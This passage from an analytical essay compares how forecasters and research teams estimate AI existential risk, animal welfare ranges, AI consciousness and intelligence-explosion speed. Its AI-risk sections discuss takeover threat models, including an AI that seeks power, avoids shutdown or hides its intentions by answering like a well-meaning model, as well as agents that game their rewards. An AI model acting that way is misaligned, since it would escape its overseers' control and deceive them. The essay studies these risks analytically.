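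The breakdown also makes it easier to update old estimates. Aschenbrenner gave premise 1 a probability of 25% in 2021, and now thinks AI could bring explosive growth by the end of this decade. Garfinkel gave it 30%. Cotra's model, once corrected, has a median of 2030, which makes those figures and Wallace's 10% look much too low. Changing each to 95% and leaving the other premises alone raises Garfinkel's total to 1.3%, Aschenbrenner's to 2% and Wallace's to 16%. Judging by his own numbers, Wallace was much more sceptical about timelines than about danger, though he might object that AI which arrives early would be a different kind of AI. Thorstad's 20% for premise 2 also looks too low now that AI companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

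Soares disagreed most about what happens after something goes wrong. He doubted that a trillion-dollar disaster would come first as a warning, because an AI capable of that much damage would be nearly capable of killing everyone. If a warning did come, he expected society to fail to act on it. He argued that Covid-19 had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although only a handful of academics wanted to continue it.

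Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but offered Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples, since those much smaller disasters had turned countries against nuclear power. He thought that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments would threaten to bomb each other's computing centres rather than let anyone build another. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought an AI was unlikely to be both dangerous enough to do that and too weak to finish the job. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking about raising his probability for premise 5 for a related reason, which may be part of how he got above 10%.

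### Do six steps make the answer too low?

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. People don't like to sound overconfident, so when somebody asks them about an uncertain step they tend to give it something like 50%. With n steps, the answer then drifts towards

(1/2)ⁿ

which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps. A person who has really imagined the first four premises coming true should be much more confident about the fifth, because whatever made the first four true is probably still at work. Forecasters call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

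Carlsmith had discussed the problem in the report and included an appendix with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is a weak check, as he partly admitted, because he was already used to his six premises and knew the result.

He replied to Soares that some events do require many things to happen. Nobody should give high odds, for example, to winning the lottery and then being eaten by a shark during a lightning strike. An author has to find the steps an argument contains without adding any. Almost every story of an AI takeover includes great damage, a loss of human control and a bad outcome, so premises 4 to 6 are hard to avoid. The exceptions he could think of involved premises 2 and 3, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity or releasing one by accident.

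In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith doubted that such exceptions made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would double to 10%, but in the report he had added only a percentage point or two for them.

Soares then applied the same method to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 more years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. Soares used these numbers, which weren't his own estimates, to show that any outcome will look improbable if it has to satisfy a list of conditions. Carlsmith replied that humanity could survive without meeting all three, since even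 a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

Lifland had a related complaint, that reading the premises in order tends to make people ask whether a particular AI system would take over. But many companies and governments may build such systems, and the danger lasts until none of them can cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%. Lifland wanted forecasters to consider, as they would in a board game, which positions are safe and how likely humanity is to reach one. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about this, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other subjects.

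The opposite worry is that a vivid story makes its conclusion seem too likely. One participant in the discussion of the draft defended Carlsmith's method on those grounds, saying that people forecasting geopolitics often overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that asking about each step separately lowers their estimates. But the longest chain this participant recalled using had four steps.

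The reviewers' figures suggest that Soares was right about the direction of the bias, but that it is fairly small. Soares got 69% from the six premises and 77% from three. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, while his overall estimate was 65%. Lifland, despite his objection, got his 30% simply by multiplying. So people who find every step likely can reach a high number through Carlsmith's six premises. Splitting the argument into six premises might explain why somebody says 5% rather than 8%, but not a disagreement between 0.4% and 65%.

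### The superforecasters

In 2022 FTX's charitable foundation started a second review, by superforecasters. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paid for the review through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Twenty-one superforecasters first wrote reviews and made forecasts on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined in, and could change their forecasts one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) reported the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

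| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

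The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of the gap may be the bias Soares described. But the two figures need not match even without that bias, because the person with the median estimate on one premise is usually not the person with the median estimate on the next.

Superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith on the final question, but almost all the disagreement is about what would follow a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith gave such a disaster a 40% chance of leading to a permanent loss of human control, and they gave it 5%. They nearly agreed with him about the chance of the disaster itself. They also thought it twice as likely as he did that people would have both the means and the motive to build these systems and would find them hard to align.

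Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' view. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, the superforecasters had less of a track record on questions about the distant future, and he had already known that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer. That is reasonable, but it explains little of the gap between his estimate and theirs. With his 95% in place of their 40% on that premise, the product of their medians would still be only 0.5%.

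He was harder on himself in a footnote, where he reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers had to make him less confident. He hadn't written down beforehand what numbers he expected, so he couldn't work out how much less.

There are also reasons not to treat the superforecasters' estimates as decisive. They gave an 80% chance to the systems in premise 1 by 2070, but only 40% to artificial general intelligence by the same date. The definitions differ, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference was enough to justify such a gap. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters also badly underestimated how much companies would spend on training AI.

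### Whether the specialists agreed

The specialists were no closer to each other than the generalists were. If expertise settled these questions, they should have been closer. The four philosophers gave 12% (Ben Levinstein), 3.5% (Christian Tarsney), 2% and 0.00002%. The people who worked in AI or computer science gave 9%, 2% and less than 0.001%, and Soares, if one counts him among them, gave over 77%. Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner, Lifland and Kokotajlo, the nearest thing to a group of generalists, ranged from 0.4% to 65%. These groups are tiny, and a single outlier can widen the range of any of them, but the estimates give no evidence that training in a particular field leads to a particular answer.

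In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also worked through the argument, choosing his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's, and got 3%. He then decided that his probability for premise 4 was too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. That is close to Carlsmith's estimate, but both belonged to the small community of people who worked on AI risk, who may share assumptions as well as knowledge.

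The reviewers also found nothing comparable to the algorithmic progress figure that spoiled Cotra's forecast. Some of their objections drew on professional experience. The software engineer, for instance, thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because anyone can emit carbon but few organisations will be able to build the most powerful AI. Anyone who has worked in a large organisation could have made Nanda's remark about irrational decisions. Levinstein pointed out that humans, the only intelligent agents available for comparison, aren't especially power-seeking. These are good points, but a careful generalist could have thought of any of them.

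Nobody had yet built the systems in question, so machine learning researchers had no measurements that Carlsmith had missed. The reviews might have gained more from specialists in how states respond to disasters, nuclear accidents and new weapons, because the largest disagreement was about whether governments and companies would regain control after a catastrophe. None of the public reviews came from such a specialist. Soares and Carlsmith argued about it using the examples of Covid-19 and Chernobyl, which required no specialist knowledge.

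### Into academic print

Other researchers soon treated Carlsmith's premises as a standard statement of the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched them to its own list of claims and checked some of those claims against the evidence. In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) presented the problem of power-seeking as one of two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Carlsmith kept the six premises when he condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

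David Thorstad, who had given the lowest estimate of all the reviewers, was one of that book's editors. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, took the argument from the chapter and developed his old objection at length. He distinguishes three claims:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

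The argument depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders have mostly supported the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people want to rule the world, and not only because they fear failing.

Those who worry about AI reply that training can produce goals much stranger than a philosopher's. One AI agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were simple systems and that a small error in an AI's goals needn't be dangerous. For example, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless.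 Modern language models also understand morality far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused for the right reasons.

That exchange proves very little, because it shows only that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, which any AI clever enough to take over the world could also do. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly announce it. A deceptive AI would give the same sensible answer as a well-meaning one.

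He is more convincing about attempts to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. The best-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting. In a simplified version, an AI can either shut down or enter one of two rooms, each with two places to stay. Its reward depends on where it is, and it is patient enough to go to the best place it can reach and stay there. If five different rewards are assigned at random to shutdown and the four places, the best one falls on shutdown only one time in five, so for most sets of goals the AI will avoid shutting down.

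Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland", which the AI can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 places to stay and the rooms have four, the best reward falls in Dreamland 96 times out of 100, so by the same reasoning most AIs would go there. If that reasoning is sound, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if it fails because a clever AI would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then counting places doesn't show that the AI would avoid shutdown either. Thorstad leans towards the second answer. Real training doesn't shuffle an AI's goals at random, so this is a serious problem for the proof.

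Carlsmith's own argument doesn't need the proof, and his premises leave some room for Thorstad's doubt. Premise 4 requires only a trillion dollars of damage, and he separately estimated a 40% chance that the problem would grow from there. He also mentioned that developers might train an AI not to harm people directly even if it still sought power in milder ways. But his reasons for the 40% are mostly about whether humans would respond in time. He says much less about how much power an AI would want, and Thorstad is right that this needs more argument.

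Thorstad's paper supports uncertainty better than it supports his own numbers. In his review he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, and his overall estimate comes to about one in five million. Showing that nobody has established a claim is a good reason not to give it 95%, but giving it 0.1% requires strong evidence that it is false, which a chatbot's good behavior and the flaws in some theorems don't provide.

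A generalist could notice Thorstad's central objection, and Garfinkel, who is one, had also questioned the instrumental convergence claim in his review. But Thorstad separated claims that others had conflated and worked through the mathematics, which took a specialist's patience and a full-length paper. A reviewer who had a questionnaire to fill in and could keep the answers short was unlikely to do that.

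## Rethink Priorities: worldview questions given to a team

Open Philanthropy gave each of its large questions to one analyst, and most outside specialists saw the answer only after it had been drafted. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018, gives similar questions to a team. According to Rethink Priorities' *Worldview Investigations Team*, the team turns philosophical and strategic problems that matter to funders into "manageable, modelable problems".

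The team's first leader was Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University who specialises in ethics and animals. When Rethink Priorities introduced the team, it also included Laura Duffy, who has a degree in statistics; Arvo Muñoz Morán, who studied mathematics, philosophy and economics; and Hayley Clatterbuck, who gave up an associate professorship in philosophy at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. By 2025 Rethink Priorities listed David Moss as the team's director.

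The team is mostly philosophers and modellers, so it relies on outside specialists for much of the science. Roughly, the philosophers decide what would count as evidence, the specialists judge whether a given animal or machine shows it, and the modellers turn those judgements into a number.

### How much a chicken can feel

The best-known example, the Moral Weight Project, slightly predates the team. Fischer ran it from May 2021 to October 2022, before he became the team's leader. It was meant to give donors a way to compare, for example, paying for malaria nets with paying for better conditions for hens. *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives figures for 11 farmed species.

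An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at one time, with the human range set at 1. The project assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers looked for abilities that might correlate with it. They started from theories of what feelings are for. Feelings might alert an animal to what is important, let it compare its options on a single scale, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals with richer emotions or more complex concepts or decisions might also feel more intensely.

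The researchers then listed over 100 indicators of such abilities, including parental care, a concept of self, and reversal learning (giving up a behaviour that used to earn a reward). They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each indicator in each species, with experts in the field doing this where possible. The modellers built several ways to convert the results into a welfare range. They dropped four, one because critics could say it was biased towards animals and another because too much data was missing. They ran simulations with the rest.

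The team then multiplied each estimate by the probability that the species is sentient. It also allowed for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than humans do, judging by how quickly a light can flicker before it looks steady to them. This second adjustment is one reason some of the upper figures exceed 1.

| Species | Median welfare range (human = 1) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
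| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken figure is mainly useful for comparing improvements in welfare. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because it leaves out how long each of them lives. Suppose, as Rethink Priorities does for illustration, that a caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a cage-free hen is a quarter as badly off. If the range of bad feelings is as wide as the range of good ones, keeping a hen out of a cage for a year is worth 0.332 × 0.25, or about 0.083 years of healthy human life. Freeing 12 hens for a year would then do as much good as giving one person a healthy year. It would take about five hens at the top of the chicken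 range, and 2,000 at the bottom.

Fischer calls the estimates placeholders, but also the best available. He is more confident in some broad comparisons. Assuming hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, he gives a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are within a factor of ten of the human welfare range.

### The assumption that matters most

Readers objected to the assumption of hedonism. Rethink Priorities agrees that it strongly affects the results, because many things that set humans apart, such as the variety of their experiences, don't make those experiences more intense. But it argues that dropping hedonism would lower the animal figures by about two thirds at most. That is small compared with the uncertainty about how to infer the intensity of an animal's experiences from a list of its abilities.

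Vasco Grilo, a persistent critic of the estimates, has a neat way to show this. In the discussion below the 2026 launch announcement of a fund that Rethink Priorities runs, he compared the welfare ranges in Fischer's later book with the number of neurons each species has. A simple formula fits them quite well:

welfare range = (neurons ÷ human neurons)^0.188

This formula illustrates what the project's method does in effect, although the project didn't use it. Shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as humans, so the formula gives them a welfare range of about 0.07. An exponent of 0.5 would give 0.001, and an exponent of 1, which Grilo considers reasonable, would give 0.000001. Going from the first figure to the last divides the value of helping a shrimp by more than 70,000, and no study of shrimp behaviour can show which exponent is right. Fischer acknowledges that there is no independent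 way to check a welfare range. He also thinks that neuron counts are a poor guide, and that some ways of using them would raise the estimates for invertebrates.

The weights on the different models matter for the same reason. A commenter on *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways* quoted the book's weights of 30% for a neurophysiological model, 10% for an "equality model" and 60% for a simple additive one, and complained that the book seems to spend only one line on them. The equality model gives every sentient animal the same welfare range as a human. With a 10% weight on it, a sentient animal's average range across the models can't fall below a tenth of a human's, whatever biologists discover. Fischer had left this model out in 2023 because including it might look like rigging the results.

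### What critics and supporters made of it

Rethink Priorities' *Broadening our moral circles* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer as saying that in fifty years he had never seen a project on ethics and animals "as philosophically and empirically daring". Others find the results hard to believe. According to Grilo, the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell (co-author of the review of growth models) both put shrimp far below 0.1% of the human range. The LessWrong critic of "report-based epistemology" also named this work as an example of it.

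Some objections are about particular species. Fischer himself finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon. He left the result alone because the two ranges overlap a lot and any correction would have been arbitrary.

The way the project handled missing research may help explain this. Academics don't like to assert anything they couldn't defend to their colleagues, so the reviewers marked a trait "unknown" when they found no research on it. The models then counted missing data as evidence against sentience and for a larger difference from humans. Fischer suspects that carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied them less.

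A critic could also argue that the estimates are too high, since scientists seldom publish evidence that an animal lacks an ability. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and would accept a discount of 25–50% for it, but not 90%. It also concedes that scoring each trait as present or absent is crude, because parental care in chickens obviously differs from parental care in humans.

### Judging whether an AI is conscious

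When Rethink Priorities turned to AI, it said it was eager to apply what it had learned from its work on animals. This led to *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026). The AI Cognition Initiative grew out of this work. It is a group within the worldview department whose members cover philosophy, machine learning, consciousness research, statistics and economics.

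Experts disagree about what consciousness is, so the model includes 13 "stances" on it. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which holds that a system is conscious if it broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Others are looser, such as the view that anything that seems like a person in conversation is probably conscious. The stances differ in which of 20 general features matter and how much. The model breaks these features down into 206 more specific indicators, such as whether the system is made of carbon compounds or how well it solves visual puzzles.

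The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Every system starts with a one in six chance of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 5. Suppose that under one stance, some feature is strong evidence of consciousness, meaning that conscious systems have it 6.7 times as often as others. If a system clearly has the feature, the odds become 6.7 to 5, a probability of 57%. The model repeats this for all the relevant evidence, then averages the results across stances, using weights from 13 experts on consciousness.

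| System | Probability of consciousness | Who judged the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | The researchers themselves |
| Chickens | 49% | Two experts |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | Sixteen experts, ten of whom answered only part |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | The researchers themselves |

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that these language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose the starting figure of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, and a different choice would change every result. They tentatively endorse the comparisons, meaning the order of the systems and how strongly the evidence counts for or against consciousness in each.

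The stances' estimates for language models range from 2% for biological analogy to 57% for cognitive complexity, yet weighting them all equally gives 8%, the same as weighting them by the experts' opinions. Those opinions therefore barely affected the headline result, which depended heavily on a starting figure that no expert could supply. The model also treats related indicators as independent, so it may count the same evidence twice. It gives humans only 85%, although there is little doubt about their case, which suggests that some stances lack good indicators.

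The paper lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models of 2024 and says it leaves out newer reasoning models, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 as a reasoning model. This is an odd mistake for a team whose disciplines include machine learning. Even without it, the results would be weak evidence about the AI systems of late 2026. The Economist used the same indicators with newer data in August 2026.

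### Hiring an economist, more or less

In 2026 the Initiative advertised for two researchers. Rethink Priorities' *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)* describes a job running experiments on how language models work. The other advertisement, *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Economics Focus)*, offered $75,900 to $125,400 a year. Only the top of that range matched the salary Open Philanthropy had offered in 2023.

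The economics researcher would start by estimating how large the market for AI companions might become, who would use them, how sensitive users are to price, and whether a few global platforms would dominate. They would also study how market structure affects a company's incentive to make its products seem human. The results should be a range of scenarios that regulators can use.

The advertisement describes this as "foundational work without clear methods or answers". The team wants candidates with interest or experience in at least one of several areas, including economics, venture capital and product strategy. It doesn't require an economics degree, and knowledge of the AI industry is only a plus. So although the team divides its work by discipline, it may still fill a specialist's place with a generalist. For example, it might hire someone from venture capital who knows AI start-ups well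 but knows very little about how economists estimate demand.

### From moral weights to money

Rethink Priorities now uses its research to distribute donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in 2026, pools money and divides it among funds for global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first payout of more than $700,000. That is far less than the $200 million budget that the model used to work out the split assumes.

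Most of the research described above bears on animals and AI minds, but so far only the animal research affects how the money is allocated. The model scores each fund under a set of worldviews (14 at launch). Each worldview combines moral weights for different species, an attitude to risk, and a view on how much the distant future counts. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, invertebrates are so numerous that small changes to their weights can shift the animal share substantially.

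At launch that share was 46%. One reader doubted this figure, given how much AI might change the world. Marcus Davis, the chief executive, replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI by 40% to allow for this. Asked where the 40% came from, he said he had informally consulted several people, including some at AI companies, and used his own judgement. He added that a 90% cut would barely change the animal share. The current method, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, allows a separate adjustment for each fund, upward or downward.

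Another reader, Nick Laing, questioned the makeup of the team more than its numbers. According to a ranking of the researchers' interests that he got from the AI model Claude, half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Because the team's model involved so many subjective choices, he thought the team should have started with more varied opinions. Davis answered that Laing had looked at the wrong people, since the project's leader had begun in global health research. He said critics should point to specific choices they thought were biased, and that he hears complaints of bias from all three camps.

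Davis is right that pointing out a specific error helps him more than voicing a suspicion. But Laing's worry applies best to inputs like the 40%, where there is no error to find and the answer depends on who is asked. A philosopher and a statistician who both care a lot about animals may share the same sympathies despite their different training. Rethink Priorities also discloses grants from several of the organisations whose funds it recommends, though it says it assesses them independently.

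Specific criticism did lead to a correction in one case. Grilo asked how the team had estimated its range for the number of hens helped per dollar spent on cage-free campaigns. Duffy explained that she had combined an outside evaluator's estimate with the campaigners' own figure of two hens per dollar. She had multiplied the campaigners' figure by 6 to 15, because campaigns make reforms happen sooner, and then cut it by 70% as "a rough guess" at how much less the next dollar achieves. While checking, she found that the upper end of the published range should have been 29 hens, not 22, and corrected it.

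The welfare range estimates also contain an arithmetic error. A worked example about hens gives 0.225 healthy human years, but its numbers yield 0.0225. The error doesn't affect the estimates themselves. Fischer thanked 15 people for their help with the project, so having more readers evidently doesn't guarantee that such errors are caught.

### Combining the parts

A team can prevent the kind of mistake that spoiled Cotra's forecast by assigning someone to study the input she neglected. One analyst could not have done Rethink Priorities' literature survey on 11 species well. But somebody still has to combine the specialists' answers, and how they do it can matter more than any single answer.

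Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* contains a good example. A donor has $10 million and cares only about humans. She is 80% inclined to distrust very optimistic estimates and 20% inclined to take them at face value. The sceptical view favours GiveWell's global health fund, and the trusting view favours Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. One method lets each view spend its share, so GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Another averages the scores and gives everything to the winner:

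| Fund | Score on the sceptical view (80%) | Score on the trusting view (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 19,796 | 20,024 | about 19,800 |
| Sentinel Bio | −5.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^31 | about 1.8 × 10^30 |

Sentinel Bio now gets the whole $10 million, although the donor is fairly sure that it would do slight harm. The trusting view counts all the future generations that a pandemic might prevent from existing, so its estimates outweigh everything else. The donor's credence in that view would have to fall to about 4% before GiveWell won. Better evidence about malaria nets wouldn't change the result, because GiveWell's score could be a billion times higher and still lose.

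The fund's researchers commissioned a report from Harry Lloyd, a philosopher who specialises in moral uncertainty, and they describe the subject as young and unsettled. They run six methods and average the results so that no single method determines the outcome. The team also relied on its own judgement and expert advice to choose how much weight each method gets.

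## Forethought: an institute built for this work

Forethought exists to do AI macrostrategy, whereas Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities also do other work. 80,000 Hours calls Forethought the clearest current example of an organisation focused on the subject, though that judgement is not fully independent, because the philosopher William MacAskill co-founded both 80,000 Hours and Forethought.

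MacAskill, Tom Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024, after a series of seminars and many shared documents. They modeled it on the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team. They planned to keep it small and to write mainly for people in think tanks, companies and government who already thought about AI.

MacAskill had been an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, according to Forethought's page *William MacAskill*. Davidson had written the explosive growth report. Dalton, the director, had led the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and had worked as an executive coach. In autumn 2025 Forethought had nine staff, six of them researchers. By mid-2026 it had 15, according to its job advertisement *Operations Associate / Manager*.

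Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a budget of $4.1 million for 2026, or $5.1 million if donors fund an expansion. The money comes from private individuals, at first just two. Although Forethought is the successor to a team that Open Philanthropy once employed, it has to find its money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving recommends it to other donors, but Dalton said that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, did not consider it a good fit.

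### Hiring and checking

In autumn 2025 Forethought advertised for research fellows at £80,000 to £105,000 a year and senior fellows at £130,000 to £150,000. According to the advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, senior candidates needed a strong record of original research and their own views on what mattered most. Junior candidates needed to reason well about numbers and concepts, and to have "a track record of getting obsessed with a project", which could be outside research. The advertisement doesn't mention a degree, a required discipline or experience in machine learning.

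Senior fellows choose their own subjects. Newer researchers usually start on a colleague's project and spend 20–50% of their time exploring their own questions. Dalton meets each of them every week. As Forethought's *Careers* explains, the team also holds weekly seminars, where everyone may comment on a draft together, work through a confusing idea at a whiteboard or question an outside researcher. The team regularly discusses which questions are worth working on. Forethought has no house views, and researchers may publish work that their colleagues strongly disagree with.

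During that hiring round, one researcher published a frank account of the job, and colleagues added comments. The researcher was used to telling senior people that part of a draft looked fake, which few junior academics would dare to do. But feedback didn't always come at the right time. Soon after joining, the researcher spent a while on a rough comparison between this field and technical AI safety, and later thought the project was misguided, partly because the two people involved hadn't coordinated properly. A colleague replied that feedback was generally good and that most joint papers had gone well.

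Several of them worried more about how similar their views were. The researcher thought the team relied too much on a narrow set of assumptions about AI, some borrowed from the same few outsiders. A colleague agreed that most of the team held views similar to those of Joe Carlsmith and some researchers at Redwood Research, but denied that the team was mostly deferring to them. Someone who had joined six weeks earlier feared an echo chamber and missed experimental work, where results expose mistakes sooner.

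MacAskill said the team lacked people who were deep in empirical detail. Another colleague wanted applicants from law, physics, political science and machine learning. They disagreed about how far to go. One thought it would be frustrating to employ people who regard AI as a normal technology, though they would make excellent visitors for a week. Another had a shortlist of people to recruit that included somebody who didn't believe in an intelligence explosion at all. (An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI does the research.)

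The seminars make it much more likely that someone will notice a bad step in an argument, but they are less useful for catching an assumption that everyone in the room shares.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out much of the team's shared outlook in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), released the day Forethought announced itself. They argue that once AI can do the thinking that human researchers do, technology will probably advance as far in ten years as it otherwise would in a hundred.

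To show what this would be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People don't think any faster, so it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

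The argument depends on how fast the supply of research could grow. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computation used to train the largest models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it three times as effective, so effective compute for training was growing more than tenfold a year. They assume that, as a result, running an AI of fixed ability takes a tenth as much computation as it did the year before. The computation available for running AI was also growing 2.5-fold a year, so companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year. That is a rise of 2,400%, while the number of human researchers rises by about 4%, so they say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster.

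They don't assume that this pace will last. They give two scenarios for the decade after AI contributes as much to research as humans do:

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computation for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |

The aggressive scenario depends on the feedback loop in AI software that Davidson had studied. They think the loop has roughly an even chance of making progress accelerate.

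To turn research into progress, they use an equation from growth theory:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The 0.75 accounts for researchers working at the same time and duplicating some of each other's work, and the 2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Both numbers come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates Davidson had also used. With research growing at 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

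A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. To reach it immediately, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)). It would then have to grow by 40% a year for ten years, or another 29-fold, to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The total increase is about 600-fold, which spread over the decade means roughly doubling research effort every year. In the conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, which gives about 300 years of progress.

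The weakest input is probably the step from training to running. The footnotes give two estimates of it. The first supports the assumption, but the second implies that it takes four times as much effective compute to halve the cost of running a model. On the second estimate, AI research effort would now be growing about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold, and growth in the conservative scenario would fall from fivefold to about threefold. That is still more than the equation requires, so an error here wouldn't change the conclusion.

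### Waiting for experiments

The form of the equation matters much more. It leaves out the time researchers have to spend waiting for experiments, a bottleneck Ben Jones had raised with Davidson.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments extremely carefully, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could also make up for slow progress in particle physics. To be cautious, they raise the required increase in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, but they still assume that enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of equipment.

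MacAskill and Moorhouse consider in a footnote what happens if it can't, and credit the point to the economist Philip Trammell. AI researchers would first take on the work that many of them can do at once. After that, adding more would achieve very little, because the remaining experiments have to happen one after another. To represent this, the footnote replaces the power of S with a logarithm, so that each tenfold increase in research adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Ten million times as much research then raises the growth of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. This barely passes the 15% target, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

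Growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade, so the ten years add up to about 70 years of progress at today's rate, less than a century. If ideas also get harder to find as quickly as in the original equation, the conservative scenario gives about 35 years and even the aggressive one gives just under 50. Technology would still advance three to five times as fast as usual, which is a lot to prepare for.

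Nobody knows whether the logarithm or the power describes research better at such a scale, since no economy has ever multiplied its research ten-million-fold. The headline depends on which one is assumed. An economist pointed this out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse reported it, but only in a footnote, and the main text still calls a century in a decade "more likely than not". Open Philanthropy published Trammell's review of Davidson's growth report. Forethought mentions feedback from external researchers in its job advertisement, but doesn't mention publishing it.

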